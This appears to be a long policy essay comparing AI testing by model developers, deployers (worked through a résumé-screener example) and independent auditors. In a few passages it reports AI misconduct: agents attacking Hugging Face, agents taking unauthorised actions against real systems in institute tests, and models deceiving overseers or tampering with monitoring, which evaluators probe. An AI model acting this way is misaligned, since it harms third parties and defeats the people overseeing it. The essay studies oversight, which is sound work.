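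Following this procedure does not guarantee that a developer has complied with the Act. Under Article 55, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but the code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only following the standard brings a presumption of conformity, which would oblige a regulator to treat the developer as compliant unless it could show otherwise. *Regulating AI Agents* overstates the code's legal protection by saying that it brings this presumption.

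The European Commission's position fits the weaker reading. Its *General FAQ* says that developers "may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance", and that the Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have also confirmed the code as an "adequate voluntary tool" for this purpose. Signatories can therefore show compliance more easily, but the AI Office could still find that they broke the law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can choose a different method, and those whose models were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

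### What developers have shown they can do

Large developers published their own testing policies before the law required them to. These safety frameworks describe which dangers a company tests for, which results would concern it and how it would respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore consists of commitments that at least one developer has already made.

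The weakest parts of the frameworks bear directly on testing. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most avoided firm commitments on major decisions like pausing development, using phrases such as "may consider". California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but commitments worded this way are hard to violate.

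These grades apply to documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The benchmark also comes from industries with decades of practice. Some of the documents have changed since they were graded. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the models that fall under the Californian and European rules. But a newer framework is not necessarily stricter, because Stelling and colleagues found that companies have sometimes weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification.

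OpenAI has since begun to use *safety cases*, a method from other dangerous industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument for an advanced model: the model is incapable of the harm, safeguards would prevent the harm even if it were capable, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. Good test results alone are not a safety case; someone must also explain why they show that the risk is acceptable. Writing the argument down also makes weak steps easier to find. For example, if the claim that a model is incapable of harm rests on a test with poor elicitation, a reviewer can reject the argument without running any tests.

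In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A good argument for giving developers the duty to test is that a dangerous model can do harm inside the laboratory, before any vendor or employer has access to it.

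There is also some evidence that developers act on what they find, though both examples here come from OpenAI, one of the richest companies in the field. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that evaluations had put its Astra model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which none of its earlier models had reached. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's own rules, this result required stronger safeguards. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Astra is the clearer example, because a committee may want a delay for reasons other than a test result.

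### Small and open-weight developers

The argument that developers have the money and specialists to do the testing is weaker for small developers. The European code lets small and medium-sized firms give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help finding outside evaluators, but they still have to use state-of-the-art tests. Few small firms are likely to train a model above the threshold for systemic risk.

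A small developer that does cross the threshold might save work by showing that its model is no more dangerous than an existing one. This requires detailed knowledge of the existing model, which the developer has if it built that model itself. If someone else built it, the developer needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. It therefore can't use a rival's model for the comparison if that model is available only through an API.

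Developers who publish their model's weights for anyone to download can run the same tests before release as other developers, and they have more reason to be thorough because they can't take the model back. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so testing how often it refuses dangerous requests proves little. The most important tests for these developers are those that assume the safeguards are gone. The code requires developers to consider this kind of retraining and how they plan to release the model.

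Publishing the weights also weakens two of the arguments for giving developers the duty. The developer no longer has sole access to the inside of the model, since a university or a well-equipped vendor can examine it too. A repair also no longer reaches every product, because the developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it. So testing before release becomes more important, and there is less reason to rely on the developer afterwards.

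### Self-grading and unforeseen uses

Critics object that a developer which chooses the risks, sets the limits and runs the tests is judging its own work. By the time it runs the tests, it has usually spent a great deal on the model and its competitors are about to release theirs, so it is under pressure to release. Stelling and colleagues found little inside the companies to counter this pressure. Seven of the twelve frameworks they assessed scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowered its standards, the others could follow.

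Supporters can accept all of this and still want developers to do the testing. Developers can have the best access without having the final say, and the European code puts some limits on self-grading. The AI Office can ask for more samples of test output. After release, the developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as no riskier than an earlier one. The developer can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 working days. OpenAI has gone further by admitting four outside organisations, as *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. But the developer still sets the acceptable level of risk, and an outsider who finds that a model exceeds it has no power under the code to stop the release.

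The other objection is that developers can't foresee what people will do with a model. *Regulating AI Agents* acknowledges that some risks arise only when somebody connects a model to particular tools and deploys it in a particular setting, so the developer cannot fully manage them. The European code partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to test with the tools and software they plan to use themselves or know others use with similar models. For example, a developer that knows vendors build coding agents on its models has to test its next model as a coding agent.

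The objection matters more for some dangers than for others. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, the explanation will be much the same in a tutoring app as in a customer service bot, so the developer can test for it without knowing about either. But whether a résumé screener is fair to applicants for payroll jobs depends on the vendor's instructions, the employer's cut-off and who applies. The developer could test its model on a large set of made-up résumés, and a bad result would warn every vendor of hiring software. Even if the model did well, the vendor and the employer would still have most of their own testing to do.

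## The case for testing by those who build and use systems

People who want system developers and deployers to do the testing argue that harm depends on the task, the people and the surrounding procedure, so only a test in the place of use can measure it. The payroll applicant, for example, scored 64 when the employer's cut-off was 70. With a cut-off of 60, a recruiter would have read the applicant's résumé, although the model and the vendor's instructions would have been the same.

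### The argument from context

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses the argument as a formula, B = f(M, S, C). B is the system's behaviour in use, M is the model, S is the software around it (instructions, memory, tools and interface), and C is the context, including the users, the task and the oversight. The paper describes two imaginary clinical systems built on the same model. When asked about a drug interaction, one returns the model's initial answer, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, other medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone gives both systems the same result, so it can't show which is safer.

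The effect of instructions also depends on the model. In an experiment with three models and 180 transcripts, Vishwarupe and colleagues found that instructions meant to help users check the answers raised one model's score to the top of the scale but had no effect on another's. A vendor therefore can't assume that instructions it tested on one model will work on another.

Engineers in older fields take it for granted that a system should be assessed for the conditions in which it will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024) add in *Towards AI Safety* that a car can recognise every object in a car park and still hit one, because avoiding objects also depends on how it steers.

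The best-known version of the argument is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor that is mainly about deliberate misuse. Phishing emails often contain a request to click a link before a deadline, as do many honest emails. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most defences should be outside the model, for example in email scanners.

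Their claim is narrower than their title. They exempt sexual imagery of children, which is harmful however it is used, and think the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They also want testers to keep probing models for early warning of new offensive abilities. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that blanket statements either way don't help. That seems right, given the contrast between nerve agents and résumé screening.

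The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, heard similar arguments when it collected public comments on AI accountability. Its *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) quotes the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which wanted regulators to focus on the firms that use algorithms because "operators make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned that audits before deployment may miss how a system behaves in a particular setting.

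MITRE, a research non-profit, wanted "sector regulators" to fit the rules to each use, according to NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024). On this view, an employment regulator should decide what standards a résumé screener has to meet, and a medical regulator should do the same for a diagnostic tool. NTIA agreed that some parts of an evaluation have to differ by sector, since an automated vehicle and a program that marks exams have little in common.

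### How to run a test in the place of use

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how an organisation can prepare such a test. Its example is an imaginary rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants software to rank applicants for operations controller jobs. The small employer with the résumé screener, whose figures below are also invented, could prepare its test in much the same way.

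The employer begins by writing down what the screener is for and what happens to its scores. The screener rates applicants for payroll jobs, and recruiters read only the applications that score 70 or more. Holmes and colleagues recommend talking to the people who choose the software, use it and are affected by its results, because written procedures leave out habits such as trusting whoever is at the top of the list. At the rail operator, these conversations might reveal that the ranking does not account for the ability to manage disruption. At the small employer, the payroll manager might explain that a good clerk notices when a figure looks wrong.

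Next, the employer collects cases. Its payroll vacancies have attracted 240 applications in five years. The payroll manager and a senior clerk read them all without seeing any scores and agree that 80 applicants were suitable. They use their own judgment rather than looking up who got the job because, as Castleman and colleagues point out, human recruiters also make mistakes and have biases. The employer sets half of the applications aside for later, leaving 120, of which 40 are from suitable applicants.

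An employer can add made-up pairs of stronger and weaker résumés to its tests, based on its own job advertisement. Because these are new, the model can't have seen them in training. Somebody who knows the job still has to read them. Castleman and colleagues checked 80 of their pairs by hand and removed four with errors. Roy and colleagues asked 15 experts to review theirs, and on average the experts agreed with the intended order 81% of the time.

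The employer then sets the measure and the pass mark before running the screener. Passing an unsuitable applicant wastes five minutes of a recruiter's time, while rejecting a suitable one may deprive the firm of its best clerk and the applicant of a job. The employer decides that the screener may reject at most 4 of the 40 suitable applicants, and no more than its own recruiters would. An average can hide a high failure rate in one group, so NIST recommends looking for clusters of serious failures. The employer therefore sets a separate limit for people with career gaps.

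The cut-off score needs testing too. Roy and colleagues calculated the cut-off that best matched each model's own "shortlist" or "reject" verdicts, and it ranged from 53 to 73 across four models. One of them, MiniMax-M3, gave an average score of 72.0 to a résumé with exactly the qualifications required for a software job. A cut-off of 70 would leave that applicant two points from rejection. Roy and colleagues therefore advise hiring teams to calibrate a screener on their own jobs, perhaps with a small pilot.

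Now the employer compares the screener with its existing process. Two recruiters sort the 120 résumés without seeing the scores and reject 5 of the 40 suitable applicants. The screener rejects 7, so it fails. With the cut-off at 62 it rejects only 3, though the recruiters will have more to read. But the employer chose 62 to suit these résumés, so it has to test the new cut-off on the half it put aside. There the screener rejects 4 of 40 suitable applicants and the recruiters reject 5, so the screener passes. The woman who scored 64 would now reach a recruiter.

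Even so, the comparison makes the screener look slightly better than it is. If one recruiter overlooks an applicant, the applicant may still impress a recruiter at another firm, but the screener may repeat its mistake at every employer that uses it with similar settings.

The recruiters who check the output also need to be tested. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs, with or without advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with neutral advice, they picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time. The published paper, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), adds that even people who thought the advice was poor could still be swayed by it. The participants were online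 volunteers and may be easier to sway than professional recruiters, but an employer has no reason to assume that its own staff would resist biased advice.

The employer can find out whether its recruiters catch scoring errors by planting some. It gives ten weak résumés a score of 90, mixes them with real ones and counts how many the recruiters catch. Model test results won't show this. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined sixteen benchmarks, and none of them scored whether a model's output helps the user check it. The employer also has to have recruiters read résumés below the cut-off, because otherwise even an alert recruiter can't rescue a suitable applicant who scored 55.

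The employer then runs a pilot. For two vacancies, the recruiters read every résumé and make their choices before they see the screener's scores. The employer learns whether the screener works on this year's applicants and whether it saves time, which was the reason for buying it.

After launch, the employer monitors pass rates, complaints and how often recruiters overrule a score. For each vacancy, it also reads twenty rejected résumés picked at random. Roy and colleagues warn that a change to the model, the instructions, the answer format or the screening rules can alter behaviour that passed an earlier test, so any of these changes should trigger a new test.

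The employer should decide in advance when it will stop using the screener. It might suspend the screener if two of the twenty rejected résumés turn out to be suitable, and name the manager who can order the suspension. Without a written limit, the employer would be deciding whether to give up the screener when it already depended on it.

### How many cases are enough

The screener passed its second test, in which it rejected 4 of 40 suitable applicants, or 10%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 24%. The difference between its four mistakes and the recruiters' five could easily be due to chance.

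A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose the screener wrongly rejects a share p of suitable applicants. The chance that it makes no mistake in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so if n cases show no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients in which nobody had a suspected side effect. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes how engineers use the same reasoning to certify parts.

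| Cases without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

With a single failure in 300 cases, a tester could no longer claim "under 1%". Allowing for one failure would take about 475 cases.

The small employer gets about 48 payroll applications a year, a third of them from suitable people, so it would need almost 19 years to collect 300 suitable applicants. It therefore can't honestly claim that its screener rejects fewer than 1% of suitable applicants, and it couldn't comply with a law that required it to prove this.

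A small test is still worth running because it catches large faults. If the screener rejects one suitable applicant in ten, a test on 40 suitable applicants will reveal at least one mistake more than 98% of the time. If it rejects half of them, the employer will notice without a statistician's help.

Small groups are harder to test because the rule of three also applies within subgroups such as age or sex. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains this for drug trials. If only two of the 40 suitable applicants had a career gap, the employer has learned almost nothing about career gaps. The employer can write 60 suitable résumés with gaps and test those, but only if somebody already suspects a problem with gaps.

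Detecting differences between groups takes even more data. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* uses a human baseline from a field experiment at 108 large American firms, which found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers. If a quarter of applicants normally pass, an employer would need more than 11,000 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small. Pairs of résumés that differ only in the name can reduce that number considerably, which is one reason researchers use them.

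A single employer sees too few cases to detect rare harms. Suppose the screener misreads an unusual file format and gives a zero to one suitable applicant in 10,000. If the vendor's customers screen a million suitable applicants a year, 100 people lose their chance of a job, and probably no employer sees more than one of them. The vendor could check 30,000 cases for such faults. This is cheap when software can recognise the failure, such as a blank page where the work history should be, but expensive when two people have to read each résumé to establish the right answer.

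The vendor also cannot reach 30,000 by running the same résumés repeatedly. Repetition measures how much a model's answers vary between runs, but it adds no new applicants. Roy and colleagues, for example, carried out 16,800 evaluations using 210 résumés, which they had made by editing 14 originals.

This is a problem for the argument from context, because the more closely a test matches one employer's payroll jobs, the fewer cases there are to test. A vendor can get enough cases by pooling them from hundreds of employers, but the result then describes an average employer, and this employer may differ from the average.

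### What the vendor and the employer each contribute

Neither a purely local test nor a purely central one will do, then. The vendor and the employer could divide the work like this:

| Step | Vendor (system developer) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| State the use | List the jobs and settings the screener suits | Describe the job and what happens to the scores |
| Collect cases | Provide a tool for making résumé pairs | Provide old applications and judge them |
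| Fix the pass mark | Explain the scores and known error rates | Decide which mistakes it can accept |
| Compare with people | Score the test résumés | Have recruiters sort the same résumés |
| Test the staff | Allow planted errors | Run the trial and train recruiters |
| Pilot | Hide scores until recruiters have chosen | Read every résumé |
| Monitor | Pool fault reports and announce changes | Track results and read some rejected résumés |
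| Stop | Repair or withdraw the screener | Return to reading by hand |

Several of these steps fail if either firm works alone. The employer knows the consequences of overlooking a good clerk, but without the vendor's help it can't tell whether a score of 70 means "excellent" or "barely qualified". When the vendor switches to a new model, the employer won't know that a new test is due unless the vendor says so, but only the employer has the payroll cases needed for the test. Whoever finds a fault also has to report it up the supply chain to someone who can repair it.

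Information therefore has to flow both ways. NTIA wants developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to report back on changes and actual effects. This exchange doesn't seem to happen much by itself. Xia and colleagues observe that AI developers' internal tests tend to exclude the organisations that use their systems.

NTIA's model for sharing the work is financial auditing. A company that outsources its payroll relies on an audited report about the contractor's controls rather than inspecting the contractor's computers, and it remains responsible for its own controls. NTIA argues that every organisation in an AI supply chain should likewise answer for its part. A vendor could then rely on the model developer's tests for leaks of training data, and the employer could rely on the vendor's tests for unreadable files.

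### The burden on the weakest party

One objection to testing systems where they are used is that it gives the work to the party least able to do it, such as an employer without data scientists. Holmes and colleagues concede that many organisations lack the skills for their method and that company records are often incomplete or out of date. Aylin Caliskan, senior author of the University of Washington experiment, made a similar point about recruiters: "I don't want to place all the responsibility on people using AI."

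Supporters of shared testing reply that the employer's part can be small. The vendor would build the test tool once for all its customers, and the employer would contribute what only it has, mainly a few days of the payroll manager's judgment. The effort can also depend on the stakes, so a firm that uses AI to draft its newsletter would have very little to do. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for government departments, lets each department adapt the tests to its setting, in proportion to the system's impact.

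Deployers can also get outside help. In Singapore, a pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, finished applications had more potential points of failure than models alone, because firms have to connect the model to their own data and procedures. IMDA, the government agency that co-ran the pilot, used the lessons in its voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes a permanent successor that continues to match firms with testers. These schemes rely on volunteers, who are probably keener and better organised than the typical small employer, so they may not show how much skill and money ordinary deployers have.

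Vendors may have their own reason to take on a fair share of the testing and help their customers test, because they could be liable when those customers reject job applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to large employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

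The reply is weak because when two parties share a duty, it can easily happen that neither carries it out. The vendor can blame the employer's cut-off while the employer blames the vendor's scores. NTIA endorsed shared responsibility but left the exact division to be worked out elsewhere. Unless a law or regulator assigns each step to a named party, the contract will, and a firm with 600 staff usually signs the one the vendor wrote.

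## The case for independent testing

When a vendor and an employer can blame each other for faults, neither gains much by looking hard for them. Supporters of independent testing want the tester to be someone who gains nothing from a good result.

### Why outsiders

Everyone who makes or buys the résumé screener has a reason to hope that it passes. The model developer wants to release its model, the vendor wants to sell its product, and the manager who bought it doesn't want to tell the board that the purchase was a mistake. These hopes can affect the result even if everyone is honest. A vendor that allows four mistakes and counts five can usually find one résumé that it should have labelled differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of doubts, and that safety staff can come under pressure to approve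 a release early. Some developers accept part of this argument. OpenAI, for example, describes its outside testers as a protection against "self-confirmation".

A specialist can also do the same work for many clients. A firm that has tested thirty résumé screeners knows to check how they handle career gaps and odd file formats, while the employer with 600 staff has seen only one screener. The specialist's report can also serve many buyers. Brundage and colleagues expect this to help companies and public bodies without their own experts, because they could rely on a shared assessment instead of each investigating the same model.

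An outsider can also report bad news. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. An Anthropic employee who came to the same conclusion might have found it harder to publish.

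### What an outsider needs

Hiring an outsider does not by itself make a test independent. Suppose the vendor pays a testing firm €50,000 a year, a third of the firm's income. Even if the contract guarantees the fee whatever the result, the firm knows it could lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The same problem can arise wherever the party under audit chooses and pays its auditor, as under New York City's hiring law.

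Brundage and colleagues would therefore limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Other professions use 10% or 15% of annual fees as the warning threshold, though the limit might have to be higher for AI because there are so few frontier companies to audit. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit, and people moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting their new jobs. The paper also recommends finding a way to pay auditors that doesn't depend on the companies they audit, and calls for progress on this by the end of 2026.

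Auditors also need the right to publish their findings, or at least to state what a client made them leave out. Otherwise a vendor can commission several reports and show its customers only the most favorable one.

The depth of access matters just as much. At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had only the access that any customer could get. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even early access to a finished model comes too late. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them, points to an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually test a model. Much of the risk also depends on the monitoring and procedures around a model,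 which nobody can test through an API.

Testing also takes competence. Someone testing an advanced model has to know how models can produce misleading test results, and someone testing the screener has to know what a payroll clerk does. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made the related point in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

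Finally, somebody has to act on the findings. The report may change nothing unless the vendor or the employer has to respond by a deadline, or a regulator can make them respond.

### What a frontier audit would cover

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues sets out these conditions in the most detail. Several of its 48 authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in the idea. The proposal covers companies that train the most capable models or significantly extend them. It leaves out the vendor and the employer, and applies only in part to models with downloadable weights.

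An auditor would check whether the company's safety claims are true and whether it follows its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

The auditor would look at the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can give a false impression of the rest. A company may have a well-guarded public chatbot and an internal research model with far wider permissions, so an accurate audit of the chatbot could miss the larger danger. The audit could also go out of date within days if an engineer relaxed a filter or connected the model to a new tool. Even excellent safeguards on the chatbot would not help if the model's weights sat on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without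 any safeguards.

Auditors would therefore examine computing hardware and management as well as models. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. Interviews can reveal that staff routinely skip a review that the written policy requires.

Because no audit can check everything, each one would state how much confidence it offers. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

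| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, plus some internal information | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to systems, records of decisions, safety cases, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
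| 3. High | Several years | Full access to models, training data and relevant internal messages | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of | Possibly several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that managers followed the release rules. The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. According to the paper, only level 1 was achievable at the time of writing, level 2 was expected to be ready by mid-2026,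 and the top two levels were research projects.

The costs are rough guesses, but they show who could pay. Half a million dollars is a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing, but it would ruin many vendors of hiring software.

One obstacle is that auditors have no detailed, generally accepted criteria to measure companies against, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed a weak policy perfectly. That is a real possibility, given the low marks that Stelling and colleagues gave to developers' safety frameworks.

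Stricter criteria are hard to write well. Companies will tune their products to rigid criteria, which will soon be out of date anyway, and they can look for the most lenient auditor if the criteria are loose. Brundage and colleagues want an official body to inspect the auditors and withdraw their credentials if necessary. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which does this for the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

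Customers may not create enough demand for audits either. Big buyers and insurers could insist on them, but some developers sell little or nothing to outsiders. At the higher levels, it is also hard to prove that the company has shown the auditor everything. For example, an employee can carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick without leaving a written record.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

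Both companies have begun letting outsiders work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff were getting "employee-like access". The team has six members and Anthropic can't veto its reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes notes.

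METR's first assessment from inside Anthropic, which looked at how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, showed how much difference working inside the company makes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for just over eleven weeks, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

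METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public. As a result, readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose the redactions. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

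A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report because the missing information could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason may be a good one, since the report covers how to speed up AI research. But the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement but falls short of an audit that a second auditor could repeat.

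An earlier case shows an easy way to make a company's influence visible. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it expected the company to revise the public version, so it published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated the changes, with a list of the differences.

At OpenAI, the four outside organisations are METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They get access to a handful of models, a selection of the company's internal tests, and the models' raw reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't normally show to outsiders. OpenAI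 approves the staff beforehand, decides on any request for further access, and pays for computing but not for Transluce's work.

Transluce controls what its report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is a problem because dangers inside the company were a main argument for outside testing. Transluce may disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the redactions affected its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. The complete report goes to the OpenAI committee whose chair testified in court that it has twice asked for a model to be delayed.

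Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them during training, in tests and in use by OpenAI's own staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the evaluators' right to explain publicly the limits of their work as an essential part of the agreement.

Critics think OpenAI has not given its assessors the access it promised. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's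 team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation, so an employee with a complaint about a manager might well stay silent.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but he thinks the scheme falls short of Altman's pledge.

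### Public testing institutes

Government laboratories don't depend on developers' fees. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Both have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the two laboratories found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is some of the best evidence that outside testing changes what a company releases, although it doesn't show how often developers ignore a finding.

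Public institutes can also publish unwelcome results. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK institute disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during its tests. It counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

However, public institutes generally lack the power to act on their test results. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the UK, and found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body without this authority. These bodies can tell a developer that its model is dangerous, but they can't order the developer to repair or withdraw it. The United States is outside that sample, but Brundage and colleagues say participation in outside assessments was generally voluntary at the end of 2025. A developer that expected a bad result could therefore decline the test.

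Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors working under public rules, with a regulator to punish negligent ones. They prefer this to giving the institutes legal powers and more staff because they doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough specialists, or keep up with the technology. They also don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight.

### Making audits compulsory

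Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires the audits annually from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). A mandate covers developers that would never volunteer for an audit. Its effect will depend on the standards auditors use, since an audit against a vague safety policy will usually provide little assurance.

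California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have used a reward instead. The attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm. This could attract developers that have no other reason to invite an auditor. But the organisations would also have had a reason to certify leniently to win clients. Brundage and colleagues leave open whether such legal protection is a good idea, but they warn that broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

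### Help for ordinary vendors and deployers

Most organisations that use AI will never have METR test their systems. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched deployers with testing firms, was closer to their situation. The AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot recommends starting with the risks that matter for the particular use, because ready-made tests seldom fit. It also found that organisations rarely had suitable test data, and that testers often had to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. For example, a tester of the résumé screener might check whether the software had read the employment dates correctly before assessing whether the score was fair.

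In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University offer a method that an outside assessor could use on almost any system. The method begins with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring after launch. The assessor uses prepared questions to interview these people, including engineers, end users and people affected by the system. The assessor then compares the answers, data and test results with a table of good practice and writes a report recommending improvements.

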